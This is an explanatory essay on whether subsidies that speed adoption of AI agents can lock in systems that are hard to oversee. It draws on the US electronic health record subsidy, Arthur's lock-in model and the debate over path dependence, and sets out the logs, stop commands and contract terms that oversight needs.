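# How subsidies for rapid adoption can lock in AI systems that are hard to oversee

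## Background: the health-record subsidy, AI agents and what oversight needs

Governments sometimes pay people to adopt a new technology quickly. This brings the benefits sooner, but it leaves less time to work out how to inspect, limit or remove the technology. If subsidies bring a technology into use before anyone has settled how to oversee it, can people fix that later?

Governments and suppliers are paying, in several ways, to get AI agents into use fast. Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using software tools, files or websites. Nobody yet has a long record of what happens after these payments, but there is one for an older subsidy in American medicine. From 2011 the US government paid hospitals and doctors tens of billions of dollars to use electronic health records (EHRs), the software in which they keep patient records.

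### The health-record subsidy in outline

The money came from the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, part of an economic stimulus law signed on 17 February 2009. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes mainly for older people and people on low incomes, paid bonuses to hospitals and doctors who used certified EHRs, and Medicare later cut its rates for those who did not. Legislators had reason to know that the products on sale connected badly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*, from April 2009, lists the main barriers to adoption as high cost, weak financial incentives and a lack of interoperability (the ability of systems from different suppliers to exchange and use each other's data). A federal office had been working on interoperability standards since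 2004.

Congress's budget analysts expected the bonuses, less the penalties, to cost $32.7 billion over 2009–2019, and expected Medicare and Medicaid to save $12.5 billion through better-run care. By September 2018 the two programmes had paid out $38.4 billion, according to *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Active Registrations* (2018), a tally by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. About 5,000 hospitals received $21.8 billion, and some 540,000 individual clinicians shared the rest. The final total is a little higher, since Medicaid payments continued until 2021. The overrun is hard to measure exactly because only the forecast subtracts penalties. About five-sixths of the money went out for the first four programme years, 2011 to 2014.

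The federal health-IT office publishes the official adoption figures in *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026):

| Share with an EHR (%) | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 9 | 16 | 44 | 76 | 88 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Office-based physicians | 17 | 28 | 40 | 51 | 77 | 82 | 82 | 84 | 91 |

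In January 2009, the Congressional Budget Office (2009) predicted that 45% of hospitals and 65% of physicians would have a qualifying system by 2019 without the law, and about 70% and 90% with it. With the law in place, hospitals went well past the forecast and physicians fell somewhat short of it. In a footnote to the same letter, the office also predicted that nearly everyone would adopt within 25 years even if Congress did nothing. If that was right, the subsidy sped up a move to electronic records that would have happened anyway.

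The table is easy to misread because the meaning of "having an EHR" changes over time. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* (Gabriel, 2024) describes a closely related federal series. In its early years, the series counts systems that combine patient data, medication tracking, clinicians' notes and test results. From 2014, it counts systems certified to federal requirements.

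The 9% starting point also depends on how adoption is defined. Everson, Rubin and Friedman (2020), in *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH*, reexamined the 2008 survey behind it and found that a hospital had to have all ten of a set of functions to count, so one with nine scored the same as one with none. The median hospital had six, and 73% of hospitals told a companion survey that they had at least partly implemented an EHR. Anzalone, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*, used a stricter standard, a "comprehensive" set of functions, and found that 2% of hospitals met it in 2008 and 75% in 2020. Adoption rose steeply by every measure, but the popular picture that nine out of ten hospitals were still on paper when the money arrived is wrong.

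### What an AI agent consists of

An EHR mostly stores and displays what people put into it, but an AI agent takes actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that "can plan and execute interactions in open-ended environments". According to the paper, agents deal directly with the world, for instance with a flight-booking site, whereas chatbots deal only with their users. Agents can also adapt to vague instructions, while conventional programs need exact ones.

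In an invented example, a city housing office uses an agent to handle requests for rent support. When a tenant writes that she has lost her job, the agent reads the message, opens her case file, looks up her income in a payroll register, drafts a decision and sends it to her. This requires several separate components. One is a language model, probably running on a supplier's servers. Ordinary software around the model holds the office's instructions, tracks what the agent has done and passes the model's commands to other programs. Connections give the agent access to the mail system, the case files and the register, and permissions determine which files it may open and whether it may send a letter without a clerk's approval. The system also keeps records of each step.

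Architecture here means the model, the software around it, its connections, its permissions and its records. Chan and colleagues draw a narrower boundary, counting the model and its supporting software as the agent and the tools it uses as part of its environment. The wider sense is more useful for questions of oversight because two offices can run the same model with different checks on it. One might have a clerk send what the agent drafts, while the other lets the agent send messages itself, so that the first person to notice a mistake is the tenant.

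Each connection runs through an interface, an agreed way for two pieces of software to exchange data or commands. The vendor structure is how many suppliers there are, what each controls and what their contracts allow the customer to do. In this example, one company might provide the model, the surrounding software and the case-file system, or three companies might provide one each.

### What an overseer has to be able to do

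Oversight here means that people outside the system can see what it did, understand why, stop it, correct it and replace it. Suppose the agent used last year's income, so the tenant who lost her job gets a letter refusing support and complains.

To see what happened, the office needs an audit log, which is a tamper-protected record of what each person or program did in the system and when. Many offices will already have some kind of log, but if the agent signs in under a clerk's account, the log will show that the clerk opened the file and sent the letter. Chan and colleagues propose two remedies. An agent ID would identify the particular running copy of an agent, since one model may be serving many users at once. Identity binding would tie that copy's actions to a person or company that can be held responsible for them.

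Understanding why an agent made an error takes more than a list of its actions. It also requires the message the agent read, the figure the register returned, and the instructions and model version in use that day. A good log records the message and the figure, but the supplier may hold the instructions and model version. In that case, the office's right to obtain them, or to rerun the case on the same version to see whether the error recurs, depends on the contract.

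Stopping the agent depends mainly on the interface. The office needs a command that halts the agent or holds its letters until a clerk has looked at them. Chan and colleagues call this kind of mechanism an oversight layer. A cruder method is to withdraw the agent's access to the case files. An office that runs its own case-file system can do that without asking anyone, but if the agent's supplier also runs that system, the office again depends on its contract.

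Correcting an agent's mistake involves two jobs. The first is to repair the damage by reversing the refusal, then finding every other tenant whose income the agent misread. The office needs the log to find those cases and an interface for undoing actions in bulk, which Chan and colleagues discuss under the name "rollbacks". A rollback can restore a payment, but some actions, such as sending a letter, can't be undone. The second job is to change the agent so that it stops making the mistake. Where the supplier controls the instructions or the model, the office has a say in that change only if the contract provides for it.

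Replacing an agent requires all three. A second supplier's agent has to be able to connect to the same mail, files and register. The contract has to let the office leave on terms it can afford. The office also has to take the old log with it in a form that others can read, or it can't investigate what its former agent did.

Chan and colleagues note that oversight layers and rollbacks are useful at once, even if few others adopt them, while agent IDs and common protocols for communication between agents work only if the other parties recognise them too. A single office could therefore in principle repair some gaps later by itself, if its interfaces and contract allow it. Other gaps need many organisations to act together, and those look much harder to close once everyone has installed something different. Chan and colleagues also observe that poor reliability, weak oversight and the lack of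 any recourse could hold back adoption. Buyers' reluctance puts pressure on suppliers to build these features. A subsidy that reduces this reluctance may weaken the pressure, depending on what the payer asks for in return.

### Three claims to keep apart

People who cite HITECH as a warning tend to treat three claims as one: that the subsidy sped up adoption, that adoption locked in the architecture, and that the locked-in architecture blocked oversight. Each claim needs its own evidence, because each could be true without the next.

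The first is fairly well supported for hospitals. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that were eligible for the money with hospitals that were not. Fierce Healthcare reported that adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2% a year before the law and 14.2% a year after it, while the yearly rise among ineligible hospitals went from 0.1% to 3.3%. Subtracting the change among ineligible hospitals from the change among eligible ones leaves a gain of roughly eight percentage points a year that the payments might explain. In the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), Adler-Milstein concluded that governments should perhaps use such incentives more widely where markets fail.

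The estimate probably overstates the subsidy's effect somewhat. The ineligible hospitals had barely begun adopting electronic records, so they are a weak guide to what the eligible ones would have done without the subsidy. In the figures that Everson and colleagues recovered, 28% of hospitals in 2008 were only one or two functions short of the threshold, so a modest purchase would have made them adopters.

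For physicians the case is a good deal weaker. Stephen Mennemeyer and colleagues at the University of Alabama at Birmingham found that the incentives had only a weak effect, and that doctors mostly imitated their peers or responded to mandates, as Medical Xpress (2015) reported. The official series fits this reasonably well. Physician adoption grew by about five and a half points a year between 2008 and 2010, before any bonus went out, and at almost the same pace over the next four years. (Some of the early buyers may have been acting on the promise of a bonus, which muddies the comparison.)

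However steep the adoption curve is, it cannot establish the second claim, that adoption fixed the architecture. That would require evidence that designs, interfaces and supplier relationships from the payment years outlasted better alternatives, and that they would not have done so under slower adoption. The economic theory of lock-in explains why this might happen. Users keep a technology when the expense and effort of switching outweigh the benefits of a better alternative.

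Most hospitals had started adopting an EHR by 2008, so part of any lock-in predates the subsidy. Hospital systems also kept changing after it. Gabriel reports that the share of hospitals able to find, send, receive and integrate outside patient data rose from 23% in 2014 to 70% in 2023. This is evidence against any claim that the architecture froze, although the change took nine years, and only 16% of office-based physicians could do the same by 2021.

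The third claim matters most for AI agents, and the health-record evidence bears on it least directly. The exchange of patient data between hospitals indicates how open the interfaces are, but it is not oversight. Informed people disagree even about what held back data exchange. In *The HITECH Era in Retrospect*, an opinion article by two veterans of the field, Halamka and Tripathi (2017) argue that the programme demanded interoperability before anyone had built what it depends on, such as a national way of matching patients to their records, a directory of electronic addresses and common privacy rules. They call "information blocking", the idea that data did not flow because of deliberate obstruction, a myth. Congress had taken the opposite view the year before, when it included measures against information blocking in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

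If Halamka and Tripathi are right, much of the failure came from missing institutions and missing demand, which better-designed software would not have fixed. The same could happen in the housing office, where an agent might keep a perfect log that nobody is assigned to read. So a case supports the third claim only if it shows that someone with the authority and a reason to look, stop or switch tried to do so, and that the interface, the contract or the log prevented it.

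## Why early choices can become hard to reverse

The claim that fast adoption locks in an architecture comes from a 1980s economic theory about technologies that become more useful to each user as more people use them. W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford University, illustrated it with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers use both sides until one gets ahead by chance. Everyone else then has a strong reason to join it, and soon all the traffic keeps to that side. An onlooker couldn't have predicted which side would win, and it needn't be the better one. Paying a few drivers to change sides afterwards would achieve nothing useful.

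### Arthur's model

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned the island into a model, and Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, published the version that economists usually cite. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each knows what both technologies currently offer, has to choose on the spot, and keeps the choice for good. Half of them, the R-types, would choose A if nobody else were using either technology. The other half, the S-types, would choose B. Their payoffs are:

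| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | a_R + r × n_A | b_R + r × n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s × n_A | b_S + s × n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B. The letters r and s stand for what each existing user adds to a newcomer's payoff, and the a and b terms for what each technology is worth with no other users. An S-type starts with a preference for B, so b_S is larger than a_S. She will choose A all the same if

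a_S + s × n_A > b_S + s × n_B,

which rearranges to

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s.

The left side is A's lead in number of users. The right side is the strength of an S-type adopter's preference for B, divided by how much she values each additional user in that lead. Once the lead exceeds that figure, S-types choose A, just as R-types do. Every later adopter then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. If B's lead passes a matching threshold, the market locks into B instead.

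Suppose an S-type prefers B by 10 units, and each user by which A leads adds 0.5 units to A's value. S-types will then choose A once its lead exceeds 20 users. Because the two types arrive in random order, the lead drifts up and down until it crosses one threshold or the other, as Arthur proved it eventually must. Which one it crosses depends on the order of arrival, so even an observer who knew everyone's preferences couldn't predict it.

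Suppose each adopter of A receives a subsidy of 6 units. The S-type's preference for B shrinks from 10 to 4, and the lead that A needs falls from 20 to 8. If R-types prefer A by 10 before the subsidy, each technology would win half the time without it, after an average of about 440 adopters. With the subsidy, A wins nearly four times in five, after an average of about 300 adopters. The subsidy therefore makes A more likely to win and shortens the period in which either technology still could.

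The payment can be temporary. If the payer stopped when A's lead was nine, S-types would go back to choosing B. Twelve adopters later, the lead is 21, and A keeps the market without further payment.

Reversing the result becomes more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads by 100 adopters, that lead is worth 50 units to a newcomer. An S-type's own preference for B offsets 10 of those, so persuading one S-type to choose B takes a subsidy of more than 40 units. Persuading one R-type takes more than 60. S-types would start choosing B without a subsidy once the lead fell to 20. Reducing it from 100 to 20 would require paying 80 newcomers in a row, at a total cost of roughly 2,400 units. Starting from a lead of 1,000, the total is about 250,000, because both the number of payments and their average size grow with the lead. Arthur concluded that small subsidies to an excluded technology will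 not re-establish it, while large ones may shift the whole market to it and drive out the previously dominant technology.

This is not an argument against early subsidies in general. Arthur advised governments with a clear favourite to tilt the process at the outset, when a little money has the most effect. If a subsidy for A can lock in a badly supervised technology, the same money spent on B could have locked in a well-supervised one.

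The model assumes that nobody can wait for a better version, that nobody owns either technology or sets its price, and that adopters look only at past choices, not at what others will do next. Arthur acknowledged these limits and noted that both technologies can survive if the gains from extra users level off. Smartphone markets include examples of both coexistence and dominance by one technology. *Heterogeneous Applications and Platform Competition* (Bresnahan, Orsini and Yin, 2020) reports that Apple and Android have shared the market for years in the United States and a few other large, rich countries, while most countries have gone over to Android and smaller systems such as Windows Mobile have disappeared from the US.

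Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than his model. People adopt a technology because it suits their circumstances, the circumstances change, and by then users and their other equipment have adapted to it. He gave the narrow gauge of British railways and the programming language FORTRAN as examples of sound engineering choices that later became hard to leave. An office could become locked in to an AI agent in the same way, even if its first choice was sound. It might buy an agent to draft letters, for which a log with little detail is enough, and some years later let the same agent send them, which calls for a more detailed log.

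### Who counts the value of oversight

The adopters in Arthur's model care only about their own payoffs, but much of the benefit of good oversight goes to other people. In the housing-office example, the office pays most of the cost of keeping a complete log but shares the benefit with the tenant who wants to challenge a refusal, the auditor looking for a pattern, and the taxpayer.

Suppose, in the example, that B keeps better logs, which are worth a further 10 units to people outside the office. If adopters ignore this benefit, A and B are equally likely to win. If adopters counted it, S-types would prefer B by 20, and A would need a lead above 40 to win them over. R-types, who privately prefer A by 10, would be indifferent at the start, so B would almost always win.

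This is an ordinary externality, a benefit that the person making the choice doesn't receive, and it would produce too little oversight even if users could switch systems freely. Lock-in makes the shortfall harder to correct later. While switching is easy, a regulator who notices the shortfall can require better logs next year and expect people to comply. After lock-in, the same rule forces everyone to pay for a retrofit or a replacement, so they will lobby against it.

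### Switching costs and low opening prices

In Arthur's model, users keep one another from switching technologies, but a user can also be locked in without the influence of others. If the housing office has trained its clerks on one supplier's agent, connected the agent to the case files and taken it through a security review, the office would have to repeat all of that work to change suppliers, even if no other city uses the product. Economists call the burden of doing so switching costs.

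Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer surveyed the theory of both effects in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). A typical pattern is a bargain followed by a high price. Suppose changing supplier would cost the office 30 units. Once the office has settled in, its supplier can charge nearly 30 more than a rival without losing the office's business. But every supplier bidding for the original contract knows this, and competition pushes them to offer up to 30 off at the start. Over the life of the contract, the office may pay about what it would have paid if switching cost nothing.

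A very low opening price, such as the nominal prices at which AI companies have offered their products to US government agencies, is therefore not a trick in itself. It becomes a problem if the buyer underestimates the cost of leaving, or if the manager who enjoys the discount has moved on by the time her successor gets the bill. A buyer may also bargain hard over price but sign a contract that doesn't cover exporting logs or inspecting the agent's instructions. The supplier then has the advantage on those terms later too, and no early discount compensates the buyer for them. Farrell and Klemperer accepted that competition to win customers early can work well enough, but judged that incompatible products more often weaken competition and strengthen incumbents.

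In *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (1986), Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied how pricing affects adoption when a technology has a sponsor, meaning a firm that owns it and can afford to sell below cost now because it expects to earn the money back later. If only one of two rival technologies has a sponsor, it may win even when it is the worse of the two. If both have sponsors, the technology that will be better in future has the advantage, because its owner has more to gain from subsidizing early users. In Halaburda and Yehezkel's (2012) model, platforms may even pay one side of the market to join. One platform also has an advantage in their model simply because people expect others to choose it, and a prominent government contract might create such an expectation. Free offers, such as Microsoft's security upgrades for US federal agencies, are a related pricing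 tactic.

Public subsidies often work differently, since they may pay for a whole category of product. The health-record bonuses went to users of any certified system. In Arthur's model, such a payment doesn't change the lock-in thresholds, because it adds the same amount to the payoffs from A and B. But it makes people adopt sooner, and because the thresholds are counts of adopters, lock-in also comes sooner. If lock-in takes about 440 adopters, it happens after eleven years at 40 adopters a year, but after about three years at 150. Even a neutral subsidy therefore leaves less time to find flaws in the competing systems before one is locked in.

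### Most influence, least knowledge

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a new technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet see which changes it needs. By the time the harm is visible, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol, which refiners and engine makers had built their products around. Collingridge drew practical advice from this problem, usually called the Collingridge dilemma, although people often cite it as a reason for fatalism. He argued that since mistakes are certain, decision-makers should prefer options whose errors show up quickly and cost little to correct, even when another option looks somewhat better on today's evidence.

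Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, applied a similar idea to public bodies in *Some New Standards for the Economics of Standardization in the Information Age* (1987). A government agency has most power over a network technology early on, when a modest purchase or rule can tip the market, but that is also when it knows least about what to favour. David called such agencies "blind giants". He proposed keeping the contest open for longer, if necessary by supporting the systems that were behind, so that the agency could learn more before it lost its influence. This delay sacrifices some efficiency because users stay divided among incompatible systems.

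To follow this advice, a payer needs to know which features make a bad choice easy to reverse, and it knows more about that than about which AI agent will turn out best. An exportable log and a working stop command, for example, are useful whatever goes wrong. But if the payer insists on an elaborate standard before anyone has experience with agents, it may lock in that standard instead of an agent.

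### The case against lock-in

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes settled on the layout in 1873 to stop his typewriter's type bars from jamming. Employers bought QWERTY machines, so typists learned QWERTY and teachers taught it. August Dvorak's 1932 layout was supposedly much faster, but few typists learned it because machines that used it were rare, and employers had little reason to buy machines that few typists could use. David repeated a claim that a typist who switched would recover the cost of retraining within ten days.

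Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the factual basis of the story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The most impressive evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from wartime US Navy tests in which Dvorak was probably involved. A more careful government trial in 1956 found that retraining experienced typists wasn't worth the money. If the two layouts are about equally good, typists lose nothing by staying with QWERTY, so it doesn't show a market trapped in a mistake, even though it is the standard example of one.

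Liebowitz and Margolis's larger objection, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, is that writers find evidence of mere persistence and then draw conclusions that only an avoidable error would justify. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, the general term for processes in which early events shape later outcomes. First-degree path dependence is harmless persistence, as when a factory keeps its power system for decades and its owners foresaw that and chose well. In the second degree, people regret a choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. Only the third degree is a failure, because people knew of a better alternative and could have achieved it, but still didn't.

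Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that avoidable errors last. In a numerical example of Arthur's, the first adopter earns 10 from A and only 4 from B, although B becomes the better technology once enough people use it. Arthur's adopters choose A and never leave. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if someone owned B, that owner could pay early users to join and recover the money from later ones. With 100 expected adopters, they calculate, B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 units on these payments and A's owner only up to 1,450, so B's owner could outbid A's. They argue that an inferior technology can win only if someone knows enough to see the error but fails to profit from correcting it, while the adopters know almost nothing beyond their own immediate payoff.

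The video-recorder market of the 1970s is a real-world case in which an early lead did not last. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a bigger cassette that held more tape, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football games. When RCA began selling a four-hour VHS machine for $1,000 in the summer of 1977, Zenith, which sold Betamax machines, cut its price to $996, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months. Sony's early lead was small compared with the number of people who had yet to buy a recorder.

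Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) points out that computer users abandoned the DOS operating system for Windows despite DOS's enormous installed base. They could keep their existing hardware, whereas moving to Apple's Macintosh meant throwing much of it out. So whether users leave an old system may depend less on its size than on whether the new one works with what they already own.

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) objects that his critics have confused path dependence, a property of random processes, with chaos theory and with market failure. In a related paper, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, he argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, and that the three degrees of path dependence are of little use in studying history. He also denies that his theory calls for governments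 to pick winners. He considers the useful policy question to be whether now is the right moment to intervene in a particular market.

The degrees are more useful than David allowed, at least for judging a subsidy. It matters a great deal whether the people paying could have known better and could have done better. Legislators could have known about the poor interoperability of health records in 2009. Halamka and Tripathi disagreed with Congress about whether anything better was achievable then, and if they are right, the programme's troubles look more like an unavoidable cost of going early than a third-degree error. (One could reply that the government was free to go later.)

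The argument about owners outbidding each other doesn't fully apply to oversight. B's owner can afford to subsidise early users because later users will pay for the better product. But if B is better because it keeps a log that protects tenants, the owner has nobody to charge for that benefit, since the tenants aren't its customers. Liebowitz and Margolis say their reasoning assumes that decision-makers face the consequences of their choices. This is roughly true for typewriters and video recorders, but for a housing office's agent it is true only to the extent that courts, auditors or voters hold the office accountable for its mistakes.

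### Lock-in in the laboratory

Historical cases are hard to settle because people disagree about which technology was better. In an experiment, the researcher decides which one is better. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) put people into small artificial markets to see whether they would ever get stuck on the worse of two platforms.

Each market had four people, two of each type, rather like two buyers and two sellers. In every round, each person chose platform A or B, and earned more when more people of the opposite type and fewer of their own type chose the same one. In one version, each person earned 9 points after paying the access fee if all four used the better platform, and 7 if all four used the worse one. Anyone alone on a platform earned 1. Everyone therefore had a reason to stay with the group, even on the worse platform. A contest ran for 15 rounds. For the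 first five, the researchers allowed only one platform, often the worse one, and after that people chose freely.

Hossain and Morgan ran 60 of these contests. Every market settled on a single platform, and never on the inferior one, even when it had held a monopoly for a third of the contest. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes their summary: "Somehow, the market always manages to solve the QWERTY problem." They also told HKUST (2010), then Hossain's university, that modern examples of inferior winners are strikingly scarce. A follow-up by Hossain, Minor and Morgan, *Competing Matchmakers* (2011), again found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality.

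The result is less robust than it looks. In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian business students, using the original software, and got the same outcome. They then raised the reward for being on the inferior platform with both people of the opposite type and no rival of one's own type, in one version from 13 points to 24 before the fee. The missing rival would do better by joining, so nobody can hold that position for long, and standard theory implies that the change shouldn't matter. But in that version coordination broke down, and the better platform's share stayed below 30% for the last ten rounds. With the original payoffs, it had stayed above 80% from the eighth round on, outside the periods of forced monopoly. Heggedal and Helland interpret the increased payoff as a high profit for whoever has a platform's customers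 to themselves.

They also found that a head start mattered. When the inferior platform started with a monopoly, people were about 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform later, though the effect was less certain with the original payoffs. Even so, these markets did not get locked in as typists supposedly did. With the altered payoffs, the students did not settle on a platform, and 27% of their choices changed from one round to the next, compared with 4% with the original payoffs.

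Both experiments test only part of Arthur's theory. Participants could change platform every round without penalty, so all they could lose by leaving the early monopoly was the benefit of sharing a platform with the others. Four people who can all see the same payoff table can also coordinate much more easily than 5,000 hospitals can. Bozzo (2009), in a blog post on the original experiment, objected that its payoffs leave out learning by use and the growth of complementary products, and that payoffs more like Arthur's could easily produce lock-in. Hossain and Morgan have good evidence that small groups can settle on the platform that suits them. But the better platform was always better for the people choosing it, so the experiments didn't test whether a group would choose a platform that is better for someone else.

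### What would have to be true of AI agents

Arthur's argument applies to AI agents only if an agent becomes more valuable to one office as other offices adopt it. This could happen if software companies write connections for the most popular agent first, if staff arrive already trained on it, or if the supplier improves it by studying how people use it. The gains must also belong to a particular supplier. The critics' case is strongest if every agent can use the same connections, because growth in the number of users then helps all suppliers about equally, the lead that matters in Arthur's formula stays near zero, and an office can choose on merit.

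Lock-in can persist even though AI models improve so quickly that today's leader may look dated in two years. An office might swap one model for another in an afternoon and still keep the old connections, permissions and log format, because the clerks' routines and other software depend on them. Oversight relies heavily on these slower-changing parts, so competition between models could be fierce while the arrangements for overseeing them hardly change.

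Liebowitz and Margolis asked Arthur another good question: why would anyone adopt a technology first if it gets better as others adopt it? In an ordinary market, many buyers would wait, giving rivals time to catch up. Arthur assumed that buyers couldn't wait, which is much more realistic when a subsidy has a deadline. The health-record bonuses and the penalties that followed made waiting expensive, and payments for AI agents on similar terms would do the same.

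The critics' argument depends on buyers being able to recognise a well-supervised agent and on somebody profiting from supplying one. Liability for an agent's errors could create these conditions, and so could a purchasing rule that excludes agents without adequate logs. Either would make the office bear some of the tenant's loss. Without such a measure, suppliers may compete intensely and still neglect oversight, because nobody pays them for it.

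There is also a kind of lock-in that better contracts and interfaces wouldn't prevent, because it concerns habits. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, adapts Arthur's formula to people who are deciding whether to check an AI system's work or simply accept it. The payoff from accepting it, when n_A people do so, is

U_A = P_A(n_A) / C_A + r × n_A.

P_A is the quality of the results, C_A is the effort they take, and r is again the gain from doing what others do. Unlike in Arthur's version, quality depends on how many people have stopped checking. Quality may rise at first, but past some point it falls, as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them.

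Made-up numbers show why people might keep accepting unchecked AI output even as its quality falls. Suppose careful checking gives results of quality 90 for 3 units of effort, or 30 per unit, while accepting the output unchecked gives quality 80 for 1 unit. Unchecked quality could then fall from 80 to 31 and delegation would still give more quality per unit of effort, before counting any gain from keeping pace with colleagues. Hila calls the result delegation lock-in. Careful users stop checking because everyone around them produces more, and the group ends up worse off than if everyone had kept checking.

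Hila offers no data, and the conclusion depends largely on the formula. Dividing quality by effort almost guarantees that a poor result will look attractive if it takes little effort. Had Hila subtracted effort from quality instead, checking would score higher whenever delegated quality was below 88, as it already is in the example. Division may be about right for a routine email, but subtraction seems closer to the truth for a decision on someone's rent, where a single error can do far more harm than the loss of an hour of a clerk's time, provided that whoever decides whether to check bears the consequences of the error.

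Hila doesn't treat this outcome as inevitable either. A lasting minority of users who insist on checking could keep standards from collapsing, or institutions could change incentives by requiring disclosure, audits and records of where results came from. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly against predictions that AI will spread smoothly, because people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so adoption can branch or reverse. But even if people change their minds, a clerk needs records to start checking again, and a city needs another way to process applications if it wants to turn its agent off.

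## What the health-record payments rewarded

In Arthur's model, a subsidy is a sum of money per adopter. Real subsidies come with conditions, and both buyers and sellers adapt to them. To collect a health-record bonus, a hospital or doctor had to use software from a federal list and declare each year that they had used it in the required ways. The amount depended on when they started.

### Who could claim, and how much

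Under the rules CMS (2010) issued that July, Medicare paid doctors, dentists, podiatrists, optometrists and chiropractors, but not doctors who did 90% or more of their work in a hospital's wards or emergency room. It also paid general acute-care hospitals and small rural ones, but not psychiatric, rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. Medicaid paid some groups that Medicare didn't, including nurse practitioners, midwives and children's hospitals, according to a federal guide, *EHR Incentives & Certification*. A hospital could draw on both programmes, but a doctor had to choose one.

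A doctor's Medicare bonus was 75% of her Medicare charges for the year, up to a cap. If she started in 2011 or 2012, the cap was $18,000 in the first year, then $12,000, $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000, for a total of $44,000. A doctor with $30,000 in annual Medicare charges would reach the cap every year, since 75% of $30,000 is $22,500.

A hospital's yearly Medicare bonus came from a formula:

($2,000,000 + $200 × D) × M × T

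D is the number of patients the hospital discharged that year, counting only the 1,150th to the 23,000th. M is the share of its bed-days that Medicare patients filled, raised if the hospital gave charity care. T fell from 1 in the first year to ¾, ½ and ¼ in the next three.

A hypothetical hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year. The formula counts 8,851 of them, worth $1,770,200, so the sum in brackets is $3,770,200. Medicare patients fill 22,500 of the hospital's 50,000 bed-days, and charity care makes up 10% of its charges. Dividing 22,500 by 90% of 50,000 gives an M of one half. The hospital receives $1,885,100 in its first year, then $1,413,825, $942,550 and $471,275 in the next three, for a total of about $4.7 million.

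The totals for different starting years are:

| First year of payment | Doctor, Medicare (maximum) | Doctor, Medicaid (maximum) | Example hospital, Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $44,000 | $63,750 | $4.71 million |
| 2012 | $44,000 | $63,750 | $4.71 million |
| 2013 | $39,000 | $63,750 | $4.71 million |
| 2014 | $24,000 | $63,750 | $2.83 million |
| 2015 | $0 | $63,750 | $1.41 million |
| 2016 | $0 | $63,750 | $0 |

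The hospital could start in 2013 instead of 2011 without losing anything, but waiting until 2014 would have cost it $1.9 million, or 40% of the total. The first reporting period lasted 90 days and the fiscal year ended on 30 September, so the hospital had to have certified software in use by early July 2013. The government told doctors "It pays to get started early!" in its *EHR Incentive Payment Timeline*. A doctor who wanted the full Medicare amount had to start by early October 2012.

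The same programme also included a subsidy that didn't penalise waiting. Under Medicaid's schedule, a doctor who started in 2016 could receive as much as one who started in 2011. Medicaid was more lenient about use, though. The first-year payment was $21,250, a third of the total, and CMS's *Medicaid Promoting Interoperability Payment Schedule for Eligible Professionals* (2018) confirms that a doctor could earn it just by adopting, installing or upgrading certified software.

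From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to doctors who weren't meaningful users, starting at 1% and rising each year to a maximum of 5%, according to *Medicare and Medicaid EHR Incentive Program Basics*. A doctor with $30,000 of Medicare charges would lose $300 in the first year, which gave little reason to buy a computer system. A doctor with $300,000 would lose $3,000 in the first year and eventually perhaps $15,000 a year. Hospitals that fell short lost part of their annual rate increase.

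### What certification tested

The law gave the health department until 31 December 2009, ten months after the President signed it, to adopt a first set of software standards. The department released an interim version on 30 December and the final version in July 2010 (Federal Register, 2010). A supplier then applied to one of several testing bodies authorised by ONC, the federal health-IT office. If the product passed, the testing body reported it to ONC, which added it to a public list, according to *Certification Programs & Policy*. By 11 February 2011 the list held more than 370 products from at least 243 suppliers, according to ONC's *Electronic Health Record (EHR) Certification Program*.

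ONC refused to exempt products already on the market, even those that had passed an earlier industry scheme, so established suppliers had to take the same tests as newcomers. It argued that an exemption would undercut its long-term goals and give doctors "a false sense of security", according to Goedert's *Temporary EHR Certification Rule Out*.

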